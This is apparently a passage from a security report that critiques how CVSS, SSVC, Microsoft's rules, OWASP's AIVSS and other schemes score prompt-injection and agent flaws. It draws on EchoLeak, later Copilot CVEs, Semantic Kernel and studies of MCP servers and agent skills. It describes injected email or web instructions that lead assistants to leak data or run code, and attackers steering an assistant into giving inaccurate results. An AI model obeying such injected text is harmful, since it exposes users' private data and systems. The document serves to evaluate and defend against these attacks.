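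If the user schedules a summary for eight o'clock every morning, nobody has to do anything, and User Interaction is clearly None. The email, the model and the theft are the same as before, but under the literal reading the scheduled version would score 7.5 and the requested version 6.5. Version 4.0 handles this better because its Passive value covers people who take part just by using a system normally.

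### Complexity when the same text works only sometimes

In CVSS 3.1, Attack Complexity is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success. Suppose a prompt injection sent by email works 12% of the time. A single email will probably fail, which suggests a rating of High. But an attacker can easily send twenty, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, which suggests Low. The definition doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker may make.

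Version 4.0 moves this problem to Attack Requirements. Developers now train models to resist injections, so the analyst must also decide whether that training counts as a built-in defence under Attack Complexity. If it does, Attack Complexity will be High for nearly every injection against a recent model. Both metrics have only two values, so an attack that works 2% of the time may get the same rating as one that works 60% of the time.

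Base metrics should also stay the same over time, but an injection's success rate can change when the vendor replaces the model. A measured success rate would therefore need a date and a model version, and the CVSS vector has no field for either.

### Fifty-six attacks under four schemes

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, by Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), appears to be the first systematic test of CVSS on attacks against language models. They collected 56 attacks from research papers, eight for each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and training data poisoning. They scored each attack with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. The last two use ratings out of ten. DREAD averages five of them, and the OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact.

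They then measured how much each factor varied, since a factor with the same value for every attack can't help to rank them. Counting the values in their published CVSS vectors gives this picture:

| CVSS metric | Values across the 56 attacks |
|---|---|
| Availability | None 56 |
| Attack Vector | Network 55, Local 1 |
| User Interaction | None 50, Required 6 |
| Privileges Required | None 49, Low 7 |
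| Scope | Changed 34, Unchanged 22 |
| Attack Complexity | Low 29, High 27 |

Scope, Confidentiality and Integrity vary mainly between types of attack. For instance, all eight attacks that extract data from a model have Changed scope, High harm to confidentiality and no other harm. Within a type, attacks differ mainly in Attack Complexity. This is a problem for prompt injection, where Attack Complexity is one of the hardest metrics to define.

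Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing schemes are inadequate for such attacks, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Attackers reach online models over a network, so "Network" is the correct answer for these attacks and still distinguishes them from a flaw that requires physical access to a machine. Low variation can also come from the choice of attacks. According to SSVC, nearly all 56 had a public demonstration, as expected of attacks taken from research papers.

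The final CVSS scores also varied, with the eight prompt injections ranging from 5.9 to 9.3, across three severity labels. The indirect injection that Greshake and colleagues described scored lowest, with attack complexity rated High and user interaction rated Required, but SSVC put the same attack in its most urgent category.

A more serious weakness is that the ratings came from three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI. The researchers averaged the models' answers and reviewed their reasoning. The review caught some mistakes, such as Llama treating the attacker's own typing as user interaction. But when GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP ratings, the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed several ratings. That request may have created some of the variation the study was meant to measure.

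As a check on the method, the models also scored nine ordinary flaws that already had official ratings, and matched every CVSS value for seven of them. However, all nine had CVE numbers from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have seen the official scores in their training data, which was impossible for the new attacks because they had no official scores. Four of the 56 published scores also don't follow from their vectors. Two jailbreaks listed at 7.2 (High) should be 5.8 (Medium).

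Nobody seems to have repeated the study with human raters. People might not agree much better, since Wunder and colleagues found that analysts often changed their own ratings of ordinary flaws. But a repeat would show whether the ambiguities in the email example lead professionals to different ratings.

### EchoLeak: 9.3 or 7.5

The best-known scored attack on an agent is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025) describes it as a "zero-click" flaw in which instructions inside an email made the assistant send out sensitive data. The attack resembles the contract theft in the email example.

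Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, and the NVD scored it 7.5. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both vectors, which agree on six of the eight metrics:

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| The other six | Same | Same |
| **Score** | **9.3 (Critical)** | **7.5 (High)** |

Changing Scope in the NVD's vector raises the score to 8.6, and adding a low integrity impact raises it to 9.3. Most of the gap therefore comes from where each organisation drew the boundary of Copilot, a service whose internal design outsiders can't inspect. The record includes no reasons for either choice.

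Such disagreement is normal. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) compared the two organisations' ratings of 40 flaws and found that they matched on 263 of 320 metric values, or 82.2%. Here they matched on six of eight, or 75%, which is only slightly lower, but the two differences were enough to change the severity label.

Even where the two organisations agree, their choice is open to question. Both chose None for User Interaction, but according to a social media post reproduced on Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* page, the email sits unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question. If so, a literal reading of the metric would give Required, and the scores would fall to 8.2 and 6.5.

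The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which rates flaws with SSVC, also changed its rating of EchoLeak. It first rated the technical impact as partial, then three days later as total, according to the change history on Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). SSVC users, too, have to decide how much control an attacker gains by controlling an assistant's answers.

### Later flaws in Microsoft's assistants

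Microsoft has since published several similar records. The table gives Microsoft's CVSS values, as listed in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) and *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), and in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026). The last column is a separate severity label that Microsoft assigns under its own rules. The first flaw is in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, which are programming tools, and the others are in Copilot's office assistant.

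| Flaw | Complexity | Interaction | Scope | CVSS score | Microsoft's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773, August 2025 | Low | Required | Unchanged | 7.8 (High) | Important |
| CVE-2025-59252, October 2025 | Low | None | Changed | 9.3 (Critical) | Critical |
| CVE-2026-24299, March 2026 | High | Required | Unchanged | 5.3 (Medium) | Critical |
| CVE-2026-26164, May 2026 | Low | None | Unchanged | 7.5 (High) | Critical |
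| CVE-2026-42824, June 2026 | Low | Required | Unchanged | 6.5 (Medium) | Critical |

In October 2025, Microsoft used the same vector it had given EchoLeak. By May 2026, it was using the vector the NVD had given EchoLeak. Microsoft may have changed how it scores such flaws, or the flaws may have crossed different boundaries. The descriptions are too short to tell. Another flaw, CVE-2026-26133 from March 2026, has the same one-sentence description as EchoLeak, but GCVE (2026) lists Microsoft's score as 7.1, with Required interaction and Unchanged scope.

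Analysts could disagree even about the Attack Vector of the GitHub Copilot flaw. Microsoft rated it Local, a value that CVSS also uses when an attacker relies on someone to open a harmful file on their own computer. But a coding agent may read a harmful file because a stranger put it in a shared project, and an analyst who traced the text back to that stranger would choose Network. That would raise the score from 7.8 to 8.8.

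CVE-2026-42824, known as SearchLeak, has two published scores that differ only in the User Interaction metric. Microsoft set it to Required, for a score of 6.5. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401* (2026) lists it as None, for 7.5, and NopalCyber, a security company, attributes a score of 7.5 to the NVD. The attack starts with instructions in a web address that opens Copilot's search page, so the victim presumably has to follow a link. Required therefore seems the better choice, and the case for None is much weaker than it was for EchoLeak.

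Second opinions like this will become rarer now that NIST no longer routinely scores flaws the vendor has scored. The NVD data that GCVE (2026) reproduces for CVE-2026-24299 already contains only Microsoft's score.

### Microsoft's own severity rules

Microsoft introduced a separate scheme for AI flaws in 2023, with *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The current Microsoft guidance classifies a prompt injection by what it lets the attacker do:

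| Result of the injection | Severity |
|---|---|
| Steals another user's data or acts with their privileges, with no user interaction | Critical |
| Does the same, but needs one or more clicks | Important |
| Only influences the model's output | None assigned |

These rules avoid several problems with CVSS. An analyst doesn't have to find the boundary between the model and the application, or decide whether an unreliable attack is complex. The guidance also treats interaction as clicks, so asking an assistant for a summary probably wouldn't count as interaction.

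Microsoft's labels don't follow the table consistently, though. CVE-2026-24299 and SearchLeak both require interaction according to their CVSS vectors, which should make them Important. But STAR Labs' page lists CVE-2026-24299 as Critical, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* entry does the same for SearchLeak. Microsoft describes the classes as guidelines and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Ease of exploitation can't easily explain the label on CVE-2026-24299, because Microsoft rated that flaw as High complexity. Perhaps "interaction" means different things in the two schemes.

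The mismatch affects anyone who has to choose which flaw to deal with first. The GitHub Copilot flaw has a much higher CVSS score (7.8) than CVE-2026-24299 (5.3), but Microsoft's labels rank them in the opposite order. Microsoft (2026) wrote in May that it was not changing its criteria for deciding when a flaw needs a fix, though it would keep reviewing them.

The last row of the guidance also leaves a gap, because it assigns no severity when hidden text makes the email assistant vouch for a fraudulent invoice, even if the user then pays it. Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, draws a similar line in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. It thinks CVSS works when an injection makes a chatbot look up another customer's order, but not when the model only produces harmful or misleading text. This distinction is convenient for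 a security team, but it depends on whether software or a person does what the attacker wants.

### What does a CVE identify?

CVE records work best for defects that someone can remove, such as one in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)* explains that the toolkit passed text an attacker could control to a Python function that runs text as code. A single retrieved document could therefore start a program on the computer running the agent. The flaw scored 9.8, and a new version of the toolkit fixed it. After the fix, a model might still follow an injected instruction, but it could no longer use that route to run code.

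The record for EchoLeak is less informative. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, so customers had no patch to install and no version number to check. The exploitation forecast also means little now. According to GCVE, EPSS still put the chance of EchoLeak being exploited within 30 days at 7.2% in November 2026, about eighteen months after the fix.

Microsoft files most of these flaws under "improper neutralization of special elements", a category that suggests a more complete fix than anyone has. The category suits SQL injection and similar attacks, where a programmer can make certain characters harmless. An injected email needs no special characters, since its instruction may be an ordinary polite sentence. Software that neutralised every such sentence would also remove the text the assistant is supposed to read.

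A CVE can identify the route from the text to the harm, which is the part vendors can close. But the number of open CVEs is then a poor measure of how readily the model follows a stranger's text. The six flaws in Copilot's office assistant described here, published over twelve months, all let an attacker obtain information by injecting commands. Their records don't establish whether they had a common cause. A buyer who checked the list after Microsoft had fixed all of them would have seen no open flaws.

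A vendor could try to record a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions, for example as a flaw in a particular version of the model. The analyst would then have to rate its impact with CVSS base metrics, which are meant to be the same for every user. But the impact depends on the tools and data each customer connects to the model. Following a stranger's instruction might spoil an answer in a chatbot with no tools or private data, while in the email assistant it could give away a contract.

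## AIVSS and other composite risk scores for agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a flaw's CVSS score and adds an amount for features of the agent, such as its tools, memory and freedom to act without approval. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, develops AIVSS with volunteers from companies, universities and government. The project's leader, Ken Huang, announced the current version, 0.8, in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

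### Why the designers wanted a separate score

*Decoding the Future of AI Security*, an introduction to the first AIVSS release, argues that scoring systems built for conventional software work poorly for agents because of their unusual characteristics. OWASP names three of these characteristics in version 0.8. An agent can combine several flaws on its own while pursuing a goal. It turns language into actions, so a flaw can cross from one system into another. It also behaves differently from run to run, so a flaw may take effect only some of the time.

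OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The same flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. OWASP calls the agent's abilities a "force multiplier".

The example is imperfect, because an attacker who can read the whole database through the flaw doesn't need an agent to email it. The argument works better for the email assistant. A stranger has no other way to open the user's files, so the assistant's tools create most of the harm. A score that excluded those tools would understate the flaw's severity.

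### The formula

An analyst needs four inputs:

- **C**, the flaw's CVSS version 4.0 base score.
- **F**, the sum of ten factors that describe the agent. Each factor scores 0 if the feature is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is full.
- **T**, the threat multiplier. It is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The default is 0.97.
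- **M**, the mitigation factor. It is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation. The default is 1.

The analyst first works out an uplift, which closes part of the gap between C and 10, and then applies the mitigation factor:

uplift = (10 − C) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (C + uplift) × M

The result is rounded to one decimal place and labelled on the CVSS scale, where Critical starts at 9.0, High at 7.0 and Medium at 4.0.

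In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker types malicious instructions into a public-facing agent with access to a company's internal code generation tools, and the agent infects internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4. Eight factors score 1 and two (persistence and self-modification) score 0.5, so F is 9. With the default multipliers, the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.52. The total is 9.92, which rounds to 9.9.

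### Scoring the email assistant

A reasonable CVSS 4.0 vector for the contract theft scores 7.1. It describes a network attack with low complexity, no special requirements, no privileges needed, passive user interaction and high harm to confidentiality. The table summarises OWASP's descriptions of the factors and applies them to the assistant.

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
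| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 or 1 |
| Language | Structured input only | Natural language drives planning and tool use | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 or 1 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies a lot, with weak safeguards | 0.5 or 1 |
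| Opacity | Every decision is traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 or 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory that lasts across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools or write and run code | 0 |

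Four factors could each reasonably be given either of two values. For tools, for example, a score of 0.5 means a mixture of reading and writing within tight limits, while 1 means wide powers such as control of a cloud account. The assistant fits neither description, because it can email anybody but has nothing like control of a cloud account. Depending on these choices, F could be anywhere from 4.5 to 6.5.

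| How the summary starts | CVSS score | AIVSS if F = 4.5 | AIVSS if F = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for it (passive interaction) | 7.1 (High) | 8.4 (High) | 8.9 (High) |
| It runs every morning (no interaction) | 8.7 (High) | 9.3 (Critical) | 9.5 (Critical) |

Disagreement over the four factors changes the score by at most half a point. The score changes more depending on whether the user asks for the summary or schedules it, and this moves the label from High to Critical even though both CVSS scores are High. AIVSS therefore keeps the ambiguities of CVSS and adds its own. An analyst can use it to record that the assistant acts without approval, but not how often the model follows an injection.

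### How the formula treats mild and severe flaws

The formula is easier to understand if F/10 × T is written as a single number, a. Before mitigation, the score is then

AIVSS = 10a + (1 − a)C

The first term depends on the agent and the threat multiplier, but not on how much harm the flaw does. As the agent gains features, this term grows and the CVSS score counts for less. If all ten factors score 1 and T has its default value, a is 0.97 and the score is 9.7 + 0.03C. Every flaw in such an agent scores between 9.7 and 10, whether it exposes every customer's records or slightly garbles a date.

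This problem also affects agents without all ten features. With a factor sum of 7.5, the first term alone is 7.3, so every unmitigated flaw with a published demonstration is rated High or Critical. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples have a factor sum of at least 7.5.

| OWASP's example | CVSS score | Factor sum | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
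| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Access control | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The CVSS scores cover all four severity labels, while the AIVSS scores cover two, with seven Critical and three High. OWASP tells analysts to treat scores with the same label as equivalent, so a team that follows this advice has fewer priority levels than with CVSS.

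The uplift also barely changes the order of flaws in these examples, although OWASP tells teams to prioritise by the AIVSS ranking because the uplift can change the order significantly. The only changes are that two flaws tied at 9.4 are separated and cascading failures moves ahead of identity impersonation, both of which are Critical. The order could change more in a company whose agents differ widely, but the examples provide little evidence that the extra work leads to different decisions.

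This formula adds least to the most harmful flaws, because a score near 10 has little room to rise. One full factor adds 0.77 to a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 but only 0.06 to a flaw with a score of 9.4. A force multiplier should instead add most to the most harmful flaws.

In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The assistant works alone, and OWASP scores its tools as 0 and describes the impact as low. The uplift still raises the flaw from Low to High, mainly because the assistant uses natural language, varies in its behaviour, is hard to audit and remembers earlier sessions. These features may make the manipulation easier to carry out or harder to notice, but they don't make an inaccurate answer as harmful as the theft of a contract.

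OWASP says that when the uplift is this large, the owner should restrict the agent instead of patching the flaw, because patching alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". This is often good advice, since vendors can't make a model ignore every injection. But patching lowers the score so little partly because of the formula, which would still give 6.3 in this example if engineers reduced the harm until the CVSS score was zero.

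### What the ten factors count

The factors are supposed to describe an agent, but in the examples they sometimes describe the flaw. In the untraceability example, several copies of an agent fail to log their actions correctly. OWASP scores the language and context factors as 0 because the fault is in the code and involves neither. An analyst who scored the agent itself could reasonably give both factors a 1. That would raise the factor sum from 6.5 to 8.5, and the score from 8.3 (High) to 9.2 (Critical).

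In the impersonation example, a criminal uses an agent to imitate someone on a video call and extort a chief executive. The full marks for autonomy, tools and opacity describe the criminal's agent. A company therefore could not lower this score by changing its own agents, although that is OWASP's main advice for reducing a large uplift.

Some features also count more than once. When analysts rate harm to other systems in CVSS, OWASP tells them to include every system the agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then count that reach again. In the tool misuse example, access to internal development systems raises the CVSS score and also leads to the maximum rating on the tools, identity and multi-agent factors. Setting those three factors to 0 would lower the final score only from 9.9 to 9.7, because the CVSS score was already close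 to 10. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5, the same three factors would add about 1.5 points.

The language factor hardly distinguishes one agent from another, because it scores 1 when natural language drives planning and tool use, which is true of any agent that reads text and chooses its own tools. It can still distinguish an agent from an ordinary program. Opacity separates agents even less in OWASP's examples, where it scores 1 in all ten. A factor with the same value for every agent raises every score and doesn't help a buyer choose between two assistants.

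All ten factors have equal weight. For the email assistant, raising any factor from 0 to 1 adds 0.28 to the score. Letting the assistant write and run its own code would therefore count as much as letting it coordinate with other agents, even if those agents could only check spelling. OWASP provides a table of which factors matter most for each type of risk, but the formula doesn't use it. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point when nobody has data, and they are easier to explain than invented ones, but they still assume that the factors matter equally.

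In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten types of risk. They put access control first, closely followed by critical systems and goal manipulation. But goal manipulation has the lowest score among the worked examples. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the contributors ranked a whole category and the example describes one mild case.

The average ratings of the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this as support for treating the risks as closely connected and using a weighted score, though the factor sum isn't weighted. Averages can also be close because the contributors disagreed or found the categories hard to compare.

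### Multipliers chosen by judgement

The mitigation factor affects the final label more than any of the ten features does. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, so no flaw can score above 6.7, which is Medium. Partial mitigation caps every score at 8.3, so no flaw can be rated Critical, even if attackers are exploiting it.

| Mitigation of the email assistant (C = 7.1, F = 4.5) | Score | Label |
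|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 8.4 | High |
| Partial | 6.9 | Medium |
| Strong | 5.6 | Medium |

OWASP chose 0.67 as a floor because it believes that no mitigation can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. This is reasonable, but the factor multiplies the whole score, including the part from CVSS, so it also limits how much a complete fix to an ordinary coding mistake can lower the score. OWASP meant the floor to prevent overly optimistic scores, but multiplying by 0.67 also guarantees that a strongly mitigated flaw is never rated High, however much harm it would do if the mitigation failed.

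The three levels are also too coarse to capture differences that researchers can now measure. Suppose one defence cuts the success rate of injections from 40% to 10%, and another cuts it to 0.1%. The attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts against the second, but both might count as strong. OWASP requires strong mitigations to be validated but doesn't specify the test. A defence that stops a fixed set of attack texts might fail against an attacker who adapts, so two analysts could disagree about whether it counts as strong.

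An analyst may also count the same defence several times, and OWASP has no rule against this. If the user has to approve each email before it goes out, the approval lowers the autonomy factor and can also count as mitigation. If the developer has trained the model to resist injections, the analyst might raise the attack complexity in CVSS, lower the non-determinism factor and then apply the mitigation factor.

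The threat multiplier affects only the uplift. A flaw with no known exploit gets half the usual uplift, but its CVSS base score stays the same. CVSS scores a flaw with a blank threat metric as though attackers were already using it, so the two parts of the calculation can be based on contradictory assumptions about whether attackers are using the flaw.

OWASP sets the value for a published demonstration almost as high as the value for a real attack. It argues that people can reuse an injection without programming skill, and that attackers' own agents can turn a description into a working exploit. Attack texts spread easily in public competitions, which supports this argument but doesn't explain why an unpublished flaw should get exactly half the uplift. In the goal manipulation example, raising the value from 0.5 to 0.97 moves the score from 4.7 to 7.1, so publishing one demonstration would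 change the flaw's rating from Medium to High.

### A warning that the formula ignores

OWASP rightly warns against averaging the AIVSS scores of several flaws, because the scores are not interval data. The step from 5 to 6 does not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

However, the formula conflicts with the warning, because F/10 is the average of ten ratings (none, partial or full) that have only an order. If one agent has four full features and another has nine partial ones, their factor sums are 4 and 4.5, so the second agent gets the larger uplift for the same flaw. If a partial feature counted as 0.4 instead of 0.5, the order of the ratings would be unchanged, but the second sum would fall to 3.6 and the first agent would get the larger uplift.

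The subtraction 10 − C has the same problem because it treats the distance from a CVSS score to 10 as an amount. CVSS scores only rank vulnerabilities, so a gap of 3 points has no fixed meaning, and neither does 44% of that gap.

OWASP recommends comparing severity labels and ignoring the decimals. This prevents arguments over 9.4 and 9.7, but the labels are derived from the same scores. In the memory manipulation example, an employee poisons the database that a public relations agent consults, and the score is 8.9. If an analyst raised a single factor by half a point, the score would be 9.1 and the label would change to Critical. OWASP regards a difference in label as meaningful, although the boundaries between labels are no better justified than the decimals. It took the boundaries from CVSS for consistency, but warns that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable. A company that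 must fix every Critical flaw within three days will still treat the label the same way under both systems.

Each AIVSS score also covers only one flaw, but OWASP often wants it to inform decisions about a whole agent. OWASP suggests that a committee use the scores and its own judgement to classify each system as High, Moderate or Low risk before release. It rightly rules out averaging the scores of different flaws, but gives no other way to combine them. If the email assistant had one flaw scored 8.9 and another agent had six scored 8.4, the committee would have to decide for itself which was more exposed.

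### Calibration, versions and an independent use

OWASP describes the 0.67 floor as provisional and promises to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. Researchers can measure how much a defence lowers the attack success rate or the expected loss, but an AIVSS score represents neither, so these measurements can't show whether the multiplier should be 0.67 or 0.5. OWASP would first have to decide what an AIVSS score should predict.

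The formula has changed substantially between versions. OWASP published version 0.5 in 2025 and planned to release version 1.0 soon afterwards. In version 0.5, the score was essentially the average of the CVSS score and the factor sum. The email assistant would score 5.8 or 6.8 under that formula before the threat multiplier, both Medium. Version 0.8 gives 8.4 or 8.9, both High. Without the multipliers, the new formula never gives a lower score than the old one for the same inputs. An AIVSS score is therefore hard to interpret without its version number.

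*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older formula to score threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The protocol's digital signatures protect a purchase once the user or agent has signed it, but an attacker can manipulate the product pages and messages that shape the purchase before then. The paper lists 48 threats and scores each one separately for every system design in which it could occur. Eight threats reached High in at least one design.

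Scoring a threat separately for each agent design is a good use of AIVSS, because it shows which designs the threat matters for. The older formula also separated the threats better than version 0.8 separates OWASP's examples, which are all rated High or Critical.

Aviv and colleagues then built working attacks that covered all eight High threats. The attacks confirm that these threats are real, but they only weakly support the scores without a comparison to low-scoring threats, which might have been just as easy to exploit and just as harmful. The researchers also used eight raters to test whether independent experts would assign the same severity labels. OWASP reports no such test for its own examples. Agreement among raters would make the labels more reliable, but it would not show that attackers cause more harm through High threats than through Medium ones.

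OWASP is also drafting a decision tree for agents, based on SSVC, the alternative to CVSS that leads analysts to an action instead of a number. It intends teams to use the tree with AIVSS to turn severity labels into decisions. If the tree started from the AIVSS label, the faults in the AIVSS arithmetic would carry over into those decisions. Analysts could avoid the arithmetic if the tree were instead based directly on whether the agent reads strangers' text, what it can reach and whether a person approves its actions.

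### MCP-in-SoS: scoring the code behind the tools

AIVSS depends on an analyst's judgement about each flaw. A program can instead scan code and calculate a score automatically, which makes it possible to compare hundreds of tools. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-in-SoS* for MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They analysed 222 Python servers, each with more than 100 GitHub stars, and found at least one weakness in 191.

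Their score uses two public MITRE catalogues, one of software weaknesses and one of attack patterns. For each type of weakness, they multiply five numbers. The last column gives their values for path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside the intended folder.

| Number | Source | Path traversal |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of attack | Rating in the attack catalogue | 3 |
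| Likelihood of exploit | Rating in the weakness catalogue | 3 |
| Ways to introduce the weakness | Count of development phases listed | 1 |
| Typical severity | Rating in the attack catalogue | 5 |
| Consequences | Count of consequences listed | 3 |

The product is 135. Kumar and colleagues then rescale the products so that the highest-scoring weakness gets 100, and path traversal gets 33.3.

The ratings are only ordinal, so multiplying them has the same weakness as in CVSS version 3. Multiplying by the counts is harder to defend. If MITRE's editors added a second development phase in which programmers might introduce path traversal, the product would double to 270, even though no server had become easier to attack. The two likelihoods also overlap. The likelihood of exploit is missing from 76.4% of entries in the weakness catalogue, and Kumar and colleagues fill such gaps with the likelihood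 of attack, so the formula multiplies that rating by itself.

To score a whole server, they combine the severity of its weaknesses with the number of findings, N:

server risk = √(average of the squared weakness scores) × log₁₀(N + 1)

Squaring gives more weight to severe weaknesses, and the logarithm stops very large numbers of weaknesses from dominating. But the combined score can rise after repairs. If a server has one weakness with a score of 100 and 29 with a score of 5, its risk is 28.2. If its programmers repair 25 of the minor weaknesses, the risk rises to 35.0 because the average severity of the remaining ones rises sharply. Manadhata and Wing checked their metric by testing whether it fell after programmers patched a flaw, and this score can fail that test. Kumar and colleagues also define a plain weighted sum, which would always fall after a repair, but they don't use it to rank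 servers.

The last step takes the logarithm of each server's risk and rescales the results so that the lowest-risk server in the sample scores 0 and the highest-risk server scores 100. Five equal bands divide this scale, from Very Low to Very High. Among the 191 servers with a weakness, 47.6% were High and 18.3% were Very High.

These percentages do not show that two-thirds of the servers are dangerous, because each server's rating depends on the other servers in the sample. Suppose the risks range from 5 to 150. A server with a risk of 60 would score 73, which is High. Adding one server with a risk of 500 would lower that score to 54, or Medium, even though the first server's code had not changed. Kumar and colleagues explain that they use a logarithm because a few extreme servers would otherwise squeeze the rest into a narrow range near 0. That is a sensible reason to use a logarithm on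 a graph, but using one here makes the headline percentages depend on how the researchers chose to spread out the scores.

The score has little to do with prompt injection. The closest weakness it covers, in which a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them, scores only 5 out of 100. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the real danger of this weakness depends on what the server can reach, and they exclude the model's response to injections from the study. Their method can help a programmer find a missing permission check, but it doesn't measure how easily a stranger's email would lead an agent to misuse a tool that has no coding mistakes.

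They also looked for weaknesses that occur together, which an attacker might combine. Of the servers with a weakness in a tool, 87% also had one in the connection that controls access to it. They suggest that weak access control often lets attackers reach the tools. But 154 of the 191 servers, or 81%, had missing authorisation, which is only one of the access weaknesses, so the 87% is only slightly higher than chance would produce. A server with both weaknesses is certainly worse than a server with one, but an analyst would still have to check whether the two lie on the same route.

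### Grades that come without a formula

Readers can see the faults in AIVSS and MCP-in-SoS because their designers published the calculations, but many buyers will see only a grade. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes RiskRubric, a scorecard that developers can use to check whether a model meets their standards. The Alliance considers the grades useful for purchasing and governance, and it is updating the scheme because companies' systems now include MCP servers as well as models.

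A buyer who sees only a grade can't tell whether it counts the same feature twice, whether one category can outweigh all the others, or whether adding more products to the comparison would change the grade. A vendor may have good reason to keep its formula private, since a published one is easier to game. It could still release the inputs for a few products and show how much the grade changes when each input changes.

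A buyer can test a score without knowing its formula. One test is to get two independent gradings of the same agent and see whether they agree. Another is to compare the agent's grade before and after someone removes the send tool. If removing the tool doesn't change the grade, the grade probably isn't measuring what an attacker could do with that agent. The buyer can also compare the grades of several agents with how they perform under the same attacks. This is a better test than reading the formula, because the soundness of a formula may not show how well its scores predict the results of attacks.

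## Whether different measurements of the same agent components agree

Few agents have more than one published grade, so it is hard to check whether independent grades of a whole agent agree. Checking is easier for agent skills, add-ons that tell an agent how to do a particular task, because marketplaces offer tens of thousands of them and several scanning programs have examined the same ones.

### What an agent skill contains

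A skill is a folder that contains a text file, SKILL.md, with instructions in ordinary language, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. A user installs the skill by copying the folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. The model selects a skill for a task based on a short description of the skill. The software then adds the full instructions to the model's context, and the agent may run the scripts.

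Suppose the user of the email assistant installs a skill for sorting invoices. The skill has no account or password of its own, but the assistant follows the skill's instructions with all the access the assistant already has. The same skill could do more damage in an agent that also has a command line. Authors can list the tools a skill needs, but the list doesn't confine the skill to those tools. In at least one major agent, it only lets the agent use them without asking for confirmation.

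### Capability, exposure and threat in 6,309 skills

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) profiled 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. The study left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, so its percentages describe only this sample. A language model read every file in each skill. An agent then ran all but three skills in an isolated environment, and a model from another company assessed the record of most runs. The researchers kept three measures separate.

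| Measure | What it describes | How they obtained it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the skill could have the agent do | Actions for which the files contain evidence | 4,431 skills have at least one elevated capability |
| Exposure | How severe the consequences could be | A score from 0 to 10, based on version 0.5 of AIVSS | 1,621 skills are High or Critical |
| Threat | Whether the skill is meant to do harm | A score that counts as suspicious from 0.50 and malicious from 0.70 | 338 skills are suspicious or malicious |

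Half the skills could run shell commands, which let an agent do almost anything the user can do on the computer. About a third could read files, and slightly fewer could write files or use the network. Thirteen percent could access passwords and other credentials.

The next table compares exposure with threat. "Flagged" means suspicious or malicious.

| Exposure | Benign | Flagged | Share flagged |
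|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 2% |
| High | 745 | 127 | 15% |
| Critical | 561 | 188 | 25% |

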